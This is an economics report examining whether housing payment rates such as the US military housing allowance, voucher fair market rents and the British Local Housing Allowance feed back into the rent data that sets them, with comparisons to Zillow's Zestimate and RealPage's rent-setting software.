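Most of the other American evidence is instead about whether having service members in an area raises rents. GAO tested this with county data from 2013 to 2022, excluding 2020. Its main models compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for household size, civilian population, and changes that affected all counties in a given year. Some also adjusted for unemployment.

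In seven of GAO's eight models, median rents were higher when service members made up a larger share of the county's population. The number of service members had no significant link with rents in any model, which is not surprising, since 1,000 extra people matter much less in San Diego than in a small county. GAO also ran models on year-to-year changes, in case the services consider local housing conditions when deciding where to send people. In two of the three models of this kind that looked at vacancies, a growing military share was associated with fewer empty rental homes.

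All this makes it likely that a growing base raises rents nearby, but it does not show that a higher allowance does. If a base gains 2,000 people who rent in town, more tenants compete for the same homes whether each gets $2,000 a month or $2,500. The allowance rate is not among the variables that GAO describes. Adding it would not have shown whether allowances raise rents either, because the department sets BAH from local rents. Counties with rising rents would later get higher allowances even if the allowance had no effect on rents.

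GAO's survey of local officials near bases has a similar limitation. Of the 68 who completed it, 40 thought the base raised housing costs for other residents and none thought it lowered them. Only 30 knew the current BAH rates in their community.

Much the same is true of the most specific recent claim about Hawaii. *The True Cost of the U.S. Military in Hawaiʻi* (2026), an advocacy report from the Institute for Policy Studies, attributes a 7.1 per cent increase in 2024 rents to military housing demand. That would cost each civilian renter household about $154 a month. The chapter criticises BAH at length, but its estimate covers all military demand. It measures how rents would differ if service members did not rent on the island, and paying them $100 less could have quite a different effect.

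The size of the estimate is believable. The institute calculates that service members occupy 10.3 per cent of Oahu's rental homes. This is lower than the Pentagon's 14 per cent only because the institute divides about the same number of military tenants by a larger total. Removing 10.3 per cent of demand from a market with the elasticities used above would lower rents by about 8 per cent. By the same formula, a $200 increase in the allowance would raise rents by 0.22 per cent. The military's presence can therefore have a large effect on rents even if changes in the rate have a very small one.

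The Pentagon accepted that its share of Oahu's rental market is "not negligible" but told Congress that the overall effect on rents is difficult to calculate. One reason it gave is that many landlords prefer to let their homes to holidaymakers, which also reduces the supply. The other Hawaiian islands, where service members occupy less than 1 per cent of private rentals, are a poor comparison unless a study also allows for differences in tourism, wages and land.

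### What happened on Oahu when the rate jumped

Many people on Oahu believe that rents follow BAH. In Civil Beat's *How Military Policies Drive Up Rents on Oahu* (2015), the real estate analyst Charles Wathen called the allowance a "lead indicator of where rents are headed". The article's main evidence is that the average allowance for service members living off base exceeded the fair market rent by $91 in 2012 and by $850 in 2015.

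But if landlords were quickly raising rents to match the allowance, the gap should have stayed small instead of widening. Fair market rents lag behind the market and usually track its 40th percentile, so they could have missed some of the rent increase. Still, the figures show only that the allowance rose quickly, not that landlords raised rents in response.

The allowance and the market have also moved in opposite directions. CNA's figures in the Department of Defense review show the average Honolulu allowance rising in some years and falling in others. In 2022 it fell while commercial rent indices rose sharply, so rents on the island can clearly rise without an increase in BAH. But comparing the two trends can't show whether rents would have risen faster with a higher allowance.

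The sudden changes could help show whether the allowance affects rents. For 2014 the department raised the Oahu allowance by 14.7 per cent on average, but the increase varied by rank. The monthly rate for a sergeant with dependents rose 20 per cent, from $2,256 to $2,709, while the rate for a major with dependents rose 10 per cent, from $3,558 to $3,915, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2013). If landlords respond to the rate, rents for the homes that sergeants usually take should have risen faster than rents for the homes that majors take, but no one appears to have checked whether they did.

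The Hawaii Senate resolution *Requesting a Study on the Impact of Federal Housing Allowances* (2026) notes that earlier research had not comprehensively analysed how the allowance affects rents or landlords' pricing. It asks the state's economic development department to do so with researchers at the University of Hawaii, and to report shortly before the 2027 legislative session. One of its questions is whether rents near bases cluster around the allowance levels. Some clustering would be expected, because the allowance calculation starts from the median rent and many homes rent for close to the median. A cluster that moved after the rate changed would be stronger evidence that the allowance affects rents.

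### Allowances in Europe and New Zealand

Governments elsewhere have changed their housing payments in ways that are easier to study. Most of these payments depend on the tenant's actual rent, up to a limit, so they resemble vouchers or the Overseas Housing Allowance more than they resemble BAH.

Two British studies looked at cuts. *The Incidence of UK Housing Benefit* (Gibbons and Manning, 2006) used reforms of 1996 and 1997 that lowered the maximum the government would pay towards a private tenant's rent. The new limits applied to new claims, so Gibbons and Manning could compare tenants who were subject to them with tenants who were not. *The Curious Incidence of Rent Subsidies* (Brewer, Browne and colleagues, 2019) studied the cuts to LHA that began in 2011, including the move from the median to the 30th percentile. Those cuts also reached new claimants first, and their size varied from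 place to place. Brewer and colleagues could track rents in the government's benefit records.

In the early 1990s, France extended its housing benefit to low-income people who had not qualified before, many of them students. *Are Housing Benefit an Effective Way to Redistribute Income?* (Fack, 2006) compared the rents of the poorest tenants with those of slightly better-off tenants, whose entitlements changed much less.

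Three Finnish estimates are hard to reconcile. *Housing Allowance and the Rent of Low-Income Households* (Kangasharju, 2010) compared tenants who received the allowance with similar tenants who did not. *Is the Housing Allowance Shifted to Rental Prices?* (Viren, 2013) followed recipients over several years. *Housing Allowance and Rents* (Eerola and Lyytikäinen, 2021) used a quirk in the rules by which the maximum rent the allowance would cover changed in steps with a home's floor area and the building's age. Two nearly identical flats could therefore entitle their tenants to noticeably different amounts.

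In 2005, the New Zealand government raised the maximum housing allowance in parts of Auckland. *Do Housing Allowances Increase Rents?* (Hyslop and Rea, 2019) compares rents there with rents in nearby areas that the change did not cover.

| Study | What differed | Change in rent for each extra 1.00 of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbons and Manning | UK cuts, 1996–97 | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| Brewer and colleagues | UK cuts from 2011 | About 0.10 |
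| Fack | French extension to new groups, early 1990s | 0.78 |
| Kangasharju | Finnish recipients and non-recipients | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Viren | Finnish recipients over time | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| Eerola and Lyytikäinen | Steps in the Finnish rules | About zero |
| Hyslop and Rea | Higher maximum in parts of Auckland, 2005 | About 0.33 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The Finnish results differ even though they concern much the same payment, so the studies' methods must account for much of the difference. A tenant who chooses a more expensive flat often qualifies for a larger allowance. Rents and allowances then rise together even if landlords have done nothing, and researchers have to remove that effect before attributing the rise to landlords. Comparing almost identical flats on either side of a step does this well, so Eerola and Lyytikäinen's result is the most convincing of the three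 on whether landlords charge recipients according to the allowance they receive.

Their method has the same weakness as Boning's on Oahu, because both flats are in the same market. If the allowance raises rents across a whole city by increasing demand, it raises them on both sides of the step, and the comparison can't detect the increase. The finding of zero is good evidence against price discrimination but much weaker evidence against a rise in rents through demand.

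Fack's study is more exposed to the opposite problem. The French reform gave money to new recipients, and some students could now afford to leave home and rent a small flat. It therefore increased the number of tenants as well as what each could pay. Its figure of 0.78 may be right for that kind of extension but much too high for a small increase in an existing payment, just as GAO's results on the size of the military population cannot be used for the BAH rate.

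Housing supply probably matters too. Fack attributed the large French effect mainly to the slow response of rental housing supply, which fits the American finding that extra vouchers raised rents near the FMR most where building was difficult. Supply cannot be the whole explanation, because building wasn't easy in Auckland either, and the estimate there is less than half as large. But New Zealand recipients below the maximum still had some reason to look for a lower rent, because they paid 30 cents of each extra dollar.

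The effect on rents may also depend on how easily landlords can see the payment, but a public rate does not guarantee a large effect. Many landlords may not have known about the Finnish steps, which were obscure, whereas anyone can look up the BAH rate for a given rank and ZIP code. LHA rates were also public by 2011, yet Brewer and colleagues found that landlords absorbed only about a tenth of the cut. Knowing what a tenant receives does not help a landlord much if the tenant can go elsewhere, and it gives the landlord no reason to accept less if someone else will pay the old rent.

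That last point may help explain why the two British cuts had such different results. A landlord whose tenants have lost part of their benefit can lower the rent or look for tenants who do not depend on it. In the years after the financial crisis, landlords could often find such tenants, because many people who would once have bought a home were renting. Claimants then had to cover the shortfall or move somewhere cheaper. Some of the difference may also come from the data, since a tenant's move to a worse flat will look like a rent cut by the landlord if a study has poor data on the quality of homes.

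The low estimate for the 2011 cuts is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government raised its rate. Landlords who would not lower rents when the payment fell might still raise them when it increased. With BAH, cuts and increases differ even more because members already in an area are protected from cuts. Most military tenants can still pay the same rent after a cut, so their landlords have little reason to charge less.

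## How higher rents get back into the data

If a landlord charges one tenant $50 more because a payment rate rose, the increase affects the next rate only if officials measure that home's rent, or the rents of other homes that went up with it. The survey for the US military's housing allowance (BAH) does not seem to leave out homes that service members rent. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which calculates fair market rents (FMRs), tries to leave out subsidised homes but cannot tell which tenants have vouchers. For the British Local Housing Allowance (LHA), rent officers remove benefit-funded tenancies where they can.

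No such rule can keep out an increase that has spread to other tenants through higher demand.

### What the BAH survey counts

The BAH survey covers vacant homes and runs from March to July, when most military families move. According to the Department of Defense review, the rents come from a commercial database of more than 100,000 apartments, from listings that a contractor finds on sites such as Zillow, and from military housing offices, whose staff also check that the homes meet the department's standards. The department aims for 30 to 75 homes of each type in each area, a sample meant to put the estimated median rent within 10 per cent of the true median, with 95 per cent confidence.

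A response to the allowance should show up first in vacant homes, because landlords are freer to raise the price for a new tenant. CNA found that tenants who had moved within the past year paid 7.9 per cent more on average. New BAH rates start on 1 January, so if a landlord raises the price at once, the increase can be in the survey by March and in the allowance that starts the following January. A later increase may miss the survey. For homes in the commercial database, the contractor uses the median of the monthly prices, so an increase in June would not change that home's figure.

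The survey leaves out mobile homes, furnished and seasonal lets, and income-subsidised complexes, among others. Excluding subsidised complexes keeps out rents that another programme holds down. CNA mentions no similar rule for homes that BAH recipients rent, and one would be hard to apply to an empty home because the next tenant might or might not be in the military.

The allowance can also change which neighbourhoods the department samples. The department uses only ZIP codes that together house 90 per cent of the members assigned to the area. Suppose 92 per cent of them live in older districts where the typical rent is $1,800, and 8 per cent live in a new suburb where it is $2,200. If the department takes the smallest set of ZIP codes that reaches 90 per cent, it samples only the older districts. Then the allowance rises, some families use the money to move to the suburb, and its share reaches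 12 per cent. The older districts now house less than 90 per cent of members, so the department has to include the suburb, and the median goes up even though no landlord has raised a rent.

The income test has a similar problem. The department samples places where typical civilian incomes are comparable to regular military compensation, which includes BAH. A higher allowance therefore raises the income a neighbourhood has to match to be sampled. It is unclear how strictly the department applies this test, so the effect may be small.

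If the department finds too few suitable homes, it may rely on general trends in housing costs or ask the owners of seasonal homes what they would charge for a full year. An owner who knows the BAH rate can base the answer on it, and no tenant has to agree to the price. Finally, the department smooths the results to limit yearly swings and ensure that higher ranks get higher rates. Smoothing can delay the effect of a rent increase or spread it to ranks that live in other kinds of home.

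### Military homes whose rent follows the allowance

The most direct link between the allowance and a rent is on military bases. *How a Single-Salary Compensation System Could Affect Privatized Military Housing* (Ackerman, Yellin and colleagues, 2020) reports that every agreement for privatised family housing ties the maximum rent for an active-duty family to its BAH. Roughly 90 of these agreements covered about 200,000 homes. The tie also holds when the allowance falls. When Congress phased in a 5 per cent cut to BAH between 2015 and 2019, the housing companies could not charge families the difference, and Congress ordered the department to make up the lost revenue.

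CNA also lists the companies, as "privatized housing partners", among the sources that supplement the BAH survey, but does not explain what they supply. If they supplied their own rents, last year's allowance would feed back into this year's without any landlord making a decision. The companies would also gain from a higher figure.

There is no evidence that this happens. The survey covers vacant homes, and a vacant privatised home has no single rent, because the maximum depends on the rank of the family that moves in. However, CNA's examples of excluded properties do not mention privatised homes. The department could settle this by publishing how many privatised homes, if any, are in each sample.

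Suppose 12 of the 40 homes in a sample were privatised homes at last year's rate of $2,500, and the other 28 all rented for more. The median would fall between the 8th and 9th cheapest of those 28 homes, instead of between the 14th and 15th if the privatised homes were excluded, so the new rate would be too low. In a falling market, the same 12 homes would hold the rate up. These rents would therefore mostly slow changes in the allowance, though they would also help preserve an increase that other landlords had caused.

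### Whether voucher homes count towards the FMR

The FMR measures rents without vouchers less cleanly than Collinson and Ganong's description suggests. Its rents come from the American Community Survey, a large yearly census survey. HUD noted in guidance for the 2019 rates that the survey has no question that identifies subsidised homes. HUD has to exclude non-market housing, so it uses a low rent as a sign of a subsidy.

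For each region, HUD finds the 75th percentile of the rents that public housing tenants pay, and the Census Bureau drops every home with a rent below that figure (HUD, 2025, *Calculation of HUD Fair Market Rents*). This should remove most public housing. Whether it removes a voucher home depends on the rent the tenant reports in the survey.

Suppose the cut-off is $700 and a voucher holder pays $400 towards a rent of $1,300. The Bureau drops the home if the tenant reports $400, but keeps it if the tenant reports $1,300, which includes anything the landlord added because of the voucher. A tenant with a higher income might pay and report $800. That home would also stay in, but its low reported rent would pull the FMR down.

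In *What Housing Assistance Support Recipients Report as Rent*, Kingkade (2019) compared survey answers from 2012 and 2013 with HUD's records for about 40,500 subsidised households. Most people with ordinary vouchers reported a figure closer to the full rent than to their own share. In some programmes that subsidise particular buildings, fewer than 10 per cent did. A substantial number of answers fell between the full rent and the tenant's share.

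The data therefore probably included many voucher homes at close to their full rent, at least then. The survey's instructions have since changed. In 2012 and 2013, the paper and internet versions told people to report the agreed rent even if someone else paid it, while the help text for interviewers said to leave out subsidies. Since 2017, every version has said to leave out subsidies. Kingkade found that the instructions seemed to matter after accounting for other differences between households, so fewer voucher holders may now report the full rent. Repeating the comparison would show how many still do.

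The FMR also gives most weight to new leases. HUD's *Fair Market Rents for the Housing Choice Voucher Program* (2026) sets out the method for the rates that began in October 2026. HUD starts with the 40th percentile of two-bedroom rents from 2020 to 2024, then multiplies it by the ratio of recent movers' 2024 rent to the five-year rent. Where possible, the recent-mover figure counts only people who moved in 2024. If both figures are for the same area, the five-year rent cancels out and the FMR depends only on what recent movers paid.

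A higher ceiling raised rents more in homes where a new voucher tenant moved in than in homes where the existing tenant stayed. But most voucher homes do not appear in the recent-mover figures in any one year. In Collinson and Ganong's data for 2010, only 16 per cent of continuing voucher holders had moved.

Rent increases also affect the FMR more easily than decreases do. If recent movers pay less than the five-year figure, HUD ignores the difference, and it does not let an FMR fall by more than 10 per cent in a year. Local housing agencies can submit their own rent surveys, as they have in Los Angeles and New York, but HUD says they typically do so to secure an adequate rent ceiling. These surveys are therefore more likely to come from places where an agency thinks the rate is too low.

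An FMR can affect BAH. For the fewer than 2 per cent of members stationed outside the regular housing areas, the military groups counties by their FMRs and pays a rate based on the BAH in similar counties.

### Six commercial indices in the FMR

The census rents are old by the time HUD uses them, so HUD has to update them. For the 2027 rates, it first estimates how much rents grew between 2024 and 2025, using the official consumer price index and up to six commercial measures, from Apartment List, CoStar, Cotality, Moody's, RealPage and Zillow. RealPage also sells software that landlords use to set rents, so the same company supplies both a measure of the market and a product that may influence it.

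If at least three commercial sources cover an area, HUD averages their growth rates. Otherwise it uses a regional figure. It gives the commercial average a weight of about 55 per cent and the price index about 45 per cent. Nothing in HUD's description suggests that it removes voucher homes from the commercial figures.

No single company has much influence over the result. If all six cover an area and one reports growth that is 1 percentage point too high, the average is too high by a sixth of a point. After the 55 per cent weighting, that adds about 0.09 per cent to the FMR, or $1.40 on a rate of $1,500. With only three sources, the same error would add $2.75. But if rents really rise across the market, all the indices should show it, and averaging them won't remove the increase.

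HUD chooses the weights through a small, conventional version of retraining. Each year it finds the mix of commercial and official growth rates that best matches the actual national growth in recent movers' rents, and uses that mix for the next FMRs. The commercial share was 64.8 per cent for the 2026 rates and about 10 points lower a year later, with newer data. HUD also uses statistical forecasts to carry rents forward from 2025 to the year in which the FMR applies. The FMR is therefore already partly a prediction, and HUD fits its components to rents that earlier FMRs may have affected.

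This loop takes years to complete. On the present schedule, a rent increase in 2027 would affect FMRs through the growth rates from October 2028 and through the census rents from October 2029. In its April notice, HUD (2026) reports that a commenter asked it to use private data to update FMRs every three or six months in volatile markets. That would make FMRs more current, but landlords' responses to them would also feed back into them sooner.

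### The British list of rents

Rent officers in England collect rents from letting agents, landlords and tenants. They record what tenants actually pay, for new and renewed tenancies, so an unrealistic asking price should not count. According to the Valuation Office Agency's *Local Housing Allowance List of Rents*, they also remove, "where possible", rents that housing benefit supports. The agency gives no reason there, but an obvious one would be to prevent the benefit from influencing its own level.

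This is the clearest attempt in the three programmes to keep recipients' homes out of the data, but it depends on the rent officer knowing who receives help, and a letting agent may not know or may not say. The agency also mentions only housing benefit, while many tenants now get their LHA through Universal Credit, which has replaced housing benefit for most people of working age. If officers do not remove those tenancies too, the exclusion covers a shrinking part of the programme.

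Removing recipients' rents from the data also changes the rate. If recipients mostly live in cheaper homes, the 30th percentile of the remaining rents will be higher than that of all rents.

Landlords have about six months, from April to the end of September, to respond to a new rate in time to influence the next one. While ministers froze the rates after 2020, rent officers kept compiling "shadow" lists, but nobody used them to set LHA. Landlords could therefore still respond to the allowance in those years without their rents affecting it.

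### How many of the measured homes have a subsidised tenant

The programme share is the fraction of homes in the rent data whose tenants receive the payment. It helps determine the loop gain, which is the change in the measured rent for each one-dollar change in the payment rate. If officials measure the average rent,

loop gain = programme share × increase in recipients' rents + (1 − programme share) × increase in other rents,

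with both increases in dollars per extra dollar of payment. If landlords charge only recipients more, the second part is zero and a small programme share makes the loop very weak. If the payment raises everyone's rent equally, the programme share drops out of the formula, though a larger programme will usually raise demand by more.

Collinson and Ganong report an average voucher share of about 2 per cent in 2004 in the census tracts where voucher holders lived. They also estimate that vouchers make up about 6 per cent of the rental market. The tract figure may be a share of all homes, which would explain the difference. About a third of American households rent, so 2 per cent of all homes would be roughly 6 per cent of rented ones. The tract average also gives a small rural county the same weight as a large city, so it is a poor guide to any particular market.

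The table shows how different shares would affect the average rent if other tenants' rents did not change. It uses both the $0.15 increase at the same address, which is the better guide, and the $0.46 increase in voucher rents overall.

| Voucher homes as a share of the rent data | Loop gain at $0.15 | Loop gain at $0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.3 cents | 0.9 cents |
| 6 per cent | 0.9 cents | 2.8 cents |
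| 20 per cent | 3.0 cents | 9.2 cents |

The military's share of a local market can be much larger. The Institute for Policy Studies puts it at 10.3 per cent of rented homes on Oahu. The share in the BAH survey could be higher still. Suppose the ZIP codes that house 90 per cent of the island's service members contain half of its rented homes. Service members would then occupy 0.9 × 10.3 ÷ 0.5, or about 19 per cent, of the rented homes in the sampled area.

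The survey also counts only vacant homes, and military families move often. If they move twice as often as their neighbours, about 31 per cent of the vacancies in those ZIP codes would be homes that a service member had just left. The half and the doubling are invented figures, but they show how a programme with a tenth of the market could account for nearly a third of the sample.

Some people who are not service members also receive payments that depend on BAH. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the Post-9/11 GI Bill pays students a housing allowance based on the BAH rate for an E-5 with dependents where they study. A count of military tenants near a large university would miss these students.

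### Why a percentile can move more than the average

All three rates follow a percentile of rents and not the average, and a percentile can react very differently when only some rents rise.

Suppose five homes rent for $1,000, $1,100, $1,200, $1,300 and $1,400. If the highest rent goes up by $100, the average rises by $20 and the median stays at $1,200. If the middle rent goes up by $100 instead, the average also rises by $20, but the median rises by $100.

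When rents rise slightly in a large market, a percentile rises by roughly the average increase among homes already renting for about that amount. The effect therefore depends on the programme's share of homes near the percentile rather than its share of the whole market. If voucher homes make up 6 per cent of all rented homes but 20 per cent of those near the 40th percentile, a $15 increase in their rents raises the average rent by $0.90 and the 40th percentile by about $3.

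Some clustering of this kind is likely, because agencies set rent ceilings close to the FMR and tenants have reason to look for homes near the ceiling. Eriksen and Ross found that extra vouchers raised rents near the FMR while lowering them for the cheapest homes, which also suggests clustering.

Rounding can also affect the estimate. In its guidance for checking a ZIP code's FMR, HUD groups rents into bands and assumes that homes are spread evenly within each one. Suppose 360 of 1,000 homes rent for less than $1,000, and another 200 for between $1,000 and $1,249. The 40th percentile is the 400th home, which is a fifth of the way through the second group, so the estimate is $1,050.

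Now 20 landlords raise their rents from $980 to $1,030. The average for all 1,000 homes goes up by $1. But there are now 340 homes below the band and 220 in it, and the estimate becomes

$1,000 + (60 ÷ 220) × $250 = $1,068.

If the rent on those 20 homes had risen from $1,030 to $1,080 instead, the average would again have risen by $1, but the estimate would not have changed, because every home would have stayed in the same band.

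Small samples are a bigger worry with BAH. The department's target allows an error of 5 per cent in the median, which is $125 a month on a rent of $2,500. If the survey is too high by that much, the allowance will be about $125 too high as well. In a neighbourhood where half the tenants are service members, landlords would then raise rents by about $15, based on the rough figure of 12 cents per dollar. Even if the next survey were perfectly accurate, it would include that $15.

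## Evidence from pricing models already in use

No one has followed an error in a public payment rate through several years of surveys and new rates. Better evidence comes from the Zestimate, Zillow's published estimate of value for about 104 million American homes. Buyers and sellers consult it, and Zillow uses the prices they agree on to calculate new estimates. Rent-setting software similarly recommends rents to landlords and draws on the rents they then charge.

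### Whether errors in Zillow's estimates spread

Zillow bases a Zestimate largely on the prices of similar homes that are for sale or have recently sold. If the estimate is too high, the seller may ask for too much. Zillow then raises the estimate to reflect the asking price, and the higher estimate may persuade a buyer to pay more. The sale price then affects the Zestimates of similar homes nearby.

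Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) measured each step in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* They collected Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks between March 2019 and March 2021. This gave them the estimates people had seen at the time. The history Zillow displays can differ from those estimates because Zillow sometimes recalculates old values.

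A renovated kitchen can raise both the Zestimate and the asking price, so a correlation between them doesn't show that one affects the other. Fu and colleagues therefore used three updates Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Suppose an update gives more weight to garages, and Zestimates for homes with garages jump. Sellers are unlikely to start valuing garages more in the same week, so if their asking prices jump too, the Zestimate is probably the cause.

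A 1 per cent increase in Zillow's Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73 per cent, or by 0.58 per cent among homes listed within about a month of an update. Once a home was on the market, a 1 per cent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by another 0.08 per cent for a given asking price. The second result is much less certain. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and excluding one of the updates reduced it to 0.05 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

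Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised Zillow's estimates of their value (Zestimates) by 20 per cent on average. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Sellers and buyers only partly followed the estimates, so the error shrank at each step. An error in one home's estimate would matter even less, because Zillow averages the prices of many homes.

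The simulation probably makes the error fade too quickly, because its sale prices respond to the Zestimate but not to the asking price. In the real data, a 1 per cent higher asking price was associated with a 0.94 per cent higher sale price.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If every Zestimate is 10 per cent too high, asking prices rise by about 7.3 per cent, but sale prices in the simulation rise by only 1.1 per cent. If Zillow gives asking and sale prices equal weight, the next Zestimates are about 4 per cent too high. With the missing link added, sale prices rise by about 8 per cent and the next Zestimates are nearly 8 per cent too high. The error fades in both cases, to about 0.1 per cent after five rounds in the first and 2.6 per cent in the second. The second case probably overstates the error, since some homes have features missing from the data that raise both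 asking and sale prices.

Fu and colleagues also looked for lasting effects after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Homes whose owners had set asking prices in the month before then sold for more than expected relative to the asking price in some ZIP codes, and for less in others. If the loop spread such surprises, the gap in later prices between the two groups of ZIP codes should have persisted or widened.

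Among homes listed in May and June, sale prices were about 4.7 per cent higher in the ZIP codes with positive surprises. For September and October listings, the gap was 1.7 per cent and no longer statistically significant. Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop does not make errors persist, but the gap in Zestimates before listing was still 4 per cent in November and December, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The data are better evidence that errors did not grow than that they disappeared.

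*Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, a 2024 paper, disputes the conclusion. It argues that high and low errors may not cancel out, because sellers mostly ask for more than the Zestimate, so both kinds of error could push prices the same way. This is a reasonable objection to relying on averages, but nearly all the Zestimates in the main simulation started too high, and the error still faded. The paper also suggests that the 2020 pattern may reflect the pandemic more than the loop. This objection is harder to answer because Fu and colleagues had no comparable market without Zestimates.

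Even a temporary error in an estimate can make a model look more accurate than it is if the error moves the sale price. Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 without a Zestimate, Zillow estimates $420,000, and the home sells for $408,000. Zillow would record an error of $12,000 instead of $20,000. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) builds a theoretical model in which this feedback inflates an algorithm's estimate of its own accuracy. The paper also uses Zillow's updates to identify homes whose Zestimates had been temporarily erratic, and reports a 2.22 per cent difference in sale price between matched groups.

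*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026) proposes a reason why pricing models would tend to overestimate values. The winning bidder for a home is often the one who overestimated its value most, so a model trained on sale prices predicts a typical winning bid. If future bidders treat that prediction as the normal value, they may bid even more. The argument is theoretical, and it applies less to a payment rate, because the rate is supposed to match what tenants pay and many landlords let homes at an advertised rent instead of taking bids.

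An estimate that influences prices can still help the people who use it. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a later study, *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, found the greatest gains in low-income neighbourhoods, although Zestimates are sometimes less accurate there.

### Rent-setting software

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how RealPage's newest product works. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and two others predict whether existing tenants will renew. The software combines these predictions with information about the building to recommend a rent. The landlord can reject it, but managers reportedly accept 80 to 90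 per cent of recommendations. Whether someone then rents the flat, and at what price, can become training data for the next version of the models.

The software estimates how many tenants a landlord would lose by charging more, then calculates the most profitable rent rather than matching the market rent. This can raise rents even if every prediction is accurate.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy in 50 large metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies used pricing software. By 2019 those companies ran about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the flats in the data.

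The software could affect rents by helping landlords react faster to the market. It could also lead them to charge what is best for all its users together, as if they were coordinating. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, and makes $1,000 a month on each flat after running costs. If a $30 increase drove away four tenants, the landlord would gain $2,880 from the other 96 and lose $4,000, so the increase wouldn't be worthwhile. But if two of the four moved to a building whose owner uses the same software and also makes $1,000 a month on each flat, that owner would gain $2,000, and the two landlords together would gain $880.

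In a recession, faster pricing should lower rents and fill more flats, while coordination should raise rents and leave more flats empty. Calder-Wang and Kim found that from 2008 to 2010, buildings using the software charged less and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings. During the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats, which either explanation could account for.

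Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. If the software had only helped landlords adjust prices faster, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. But higher running costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so they also estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. From this they calculated the profit margins landlords would choose on their own and those that would maximise the users' combined profit.

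Subtracting the margin each theory predicts from the actual rent gives the running cost the landlord must have had if that theory were right. Under the correct theory, unexplained changes in this cost should be unrelated to things that affect only demand and competition, such as the number of similar buildings nearby. For 2009 to 2017, the combined-profit theory fitted better both for users of RealPage's original software and for users of its rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO), but there was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, and the test for full coordination among all the merged company's users in 2018 and 2019 was inconclusive.

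Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 per flat to monthly margins in 2019. Across the 4.2 million flats they think used the software, that comes to about $1.25 billion a year, although they report $1.5 billion. The $25 is the difference between two calculated margins, not a measured rent increase. It excludes the effect of faster pricing, which more than offset the effect of coordination in Seattle in 2009, and any rent increases by landlords who don't use the software.

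RealPage disputes that its software is harmful. Its lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. In work published on PYMNTS, Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol attribute the fairly small estimated effect of coordination to full buildings, which cannot take in the tenants another landlord drives away. In the example above, the joint gain disappears if the second building has no empty flats.

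Shared information might also change rents without any coordination. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), still a preliminary draft, begins to test how much of the increase this could explain.

None of this shows that retraining caused the extra $25. Calder-Wang and Kim could not inspect the software, and they list several possible causes. Someone might have programmed it to maximise combined profits, or it might underestimate how many tenants leave when rents rise and so recommend rents that are too high.

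### The Justice Department's settlement

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The terms treat the data used to train a model separately from the data used to recommend a rent for a particular building.

RealPage may train its models on landlords' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. It can treat a lease as inactive once the data are 16 months old. Its existing models may not estimate separate effects for any area smaller than a state, and future models trained on sensitive nonpublic data may not do so for any area smaller than the country.

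When the software recommends a rent, it may use the building owner's own records and public information, but generally not other landlords' private data. There are narrow exceptions, such as allowing an owner without two years of suitable records to use data from a building in another metropolitan area. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for private information and apply the same limits to price cuts as to price increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

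The age limit delays the loop but does not break it. If a tenant signs a one-year lease in January 2026 at a recommended rent, RealPage can train on that rent in early 2027, once the lease has ended. It can still combine data from all its customers, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*. RealPage says it was already training on older data. The geographic limit may therefore matter more, because a model can no longer estimate separately how tenants respond in Austin and in Houston. But the software can still immediately use rents that competitors advertise publicly.

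RealPage agreed to follow these terms while the court considered them, and it is unclear whether the judge has since entered the final judgment. In September 2026, states were still arguing that the federal deal did not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate case, a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The judge in the District of Columbia's case against RealPage has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

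### What this suggests about a public payment rate

A Zestimate can lead a seller to ask for more, but the buyer has to pay the higher price, just as a tenant has to pay a higher rent that software recommends. Voucher holders whose rent is below the ceiling don't pay for an increase themselves, so a voucher ceiling could affect prices more than a published estimate does. The military's Basic Allowance for Housing (BAH) is closer to the private systems because service members pay for rent increases themselves.

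But a payment rate directly affects far fewer homes than Zestimates do. By the rough calculations above, about 1 per cent of an error in voucher rates survives each round, as does about 12 per cent of an error in BAH near a base, compared with 40 to 80 per cent of a general error in Zestimates. A one-off mistake in a public rate should therefore fade in fewer rounds, although each round takes a year or more. The loop can still have a lasting effect, because a rate that stays higher can keep rents higher.

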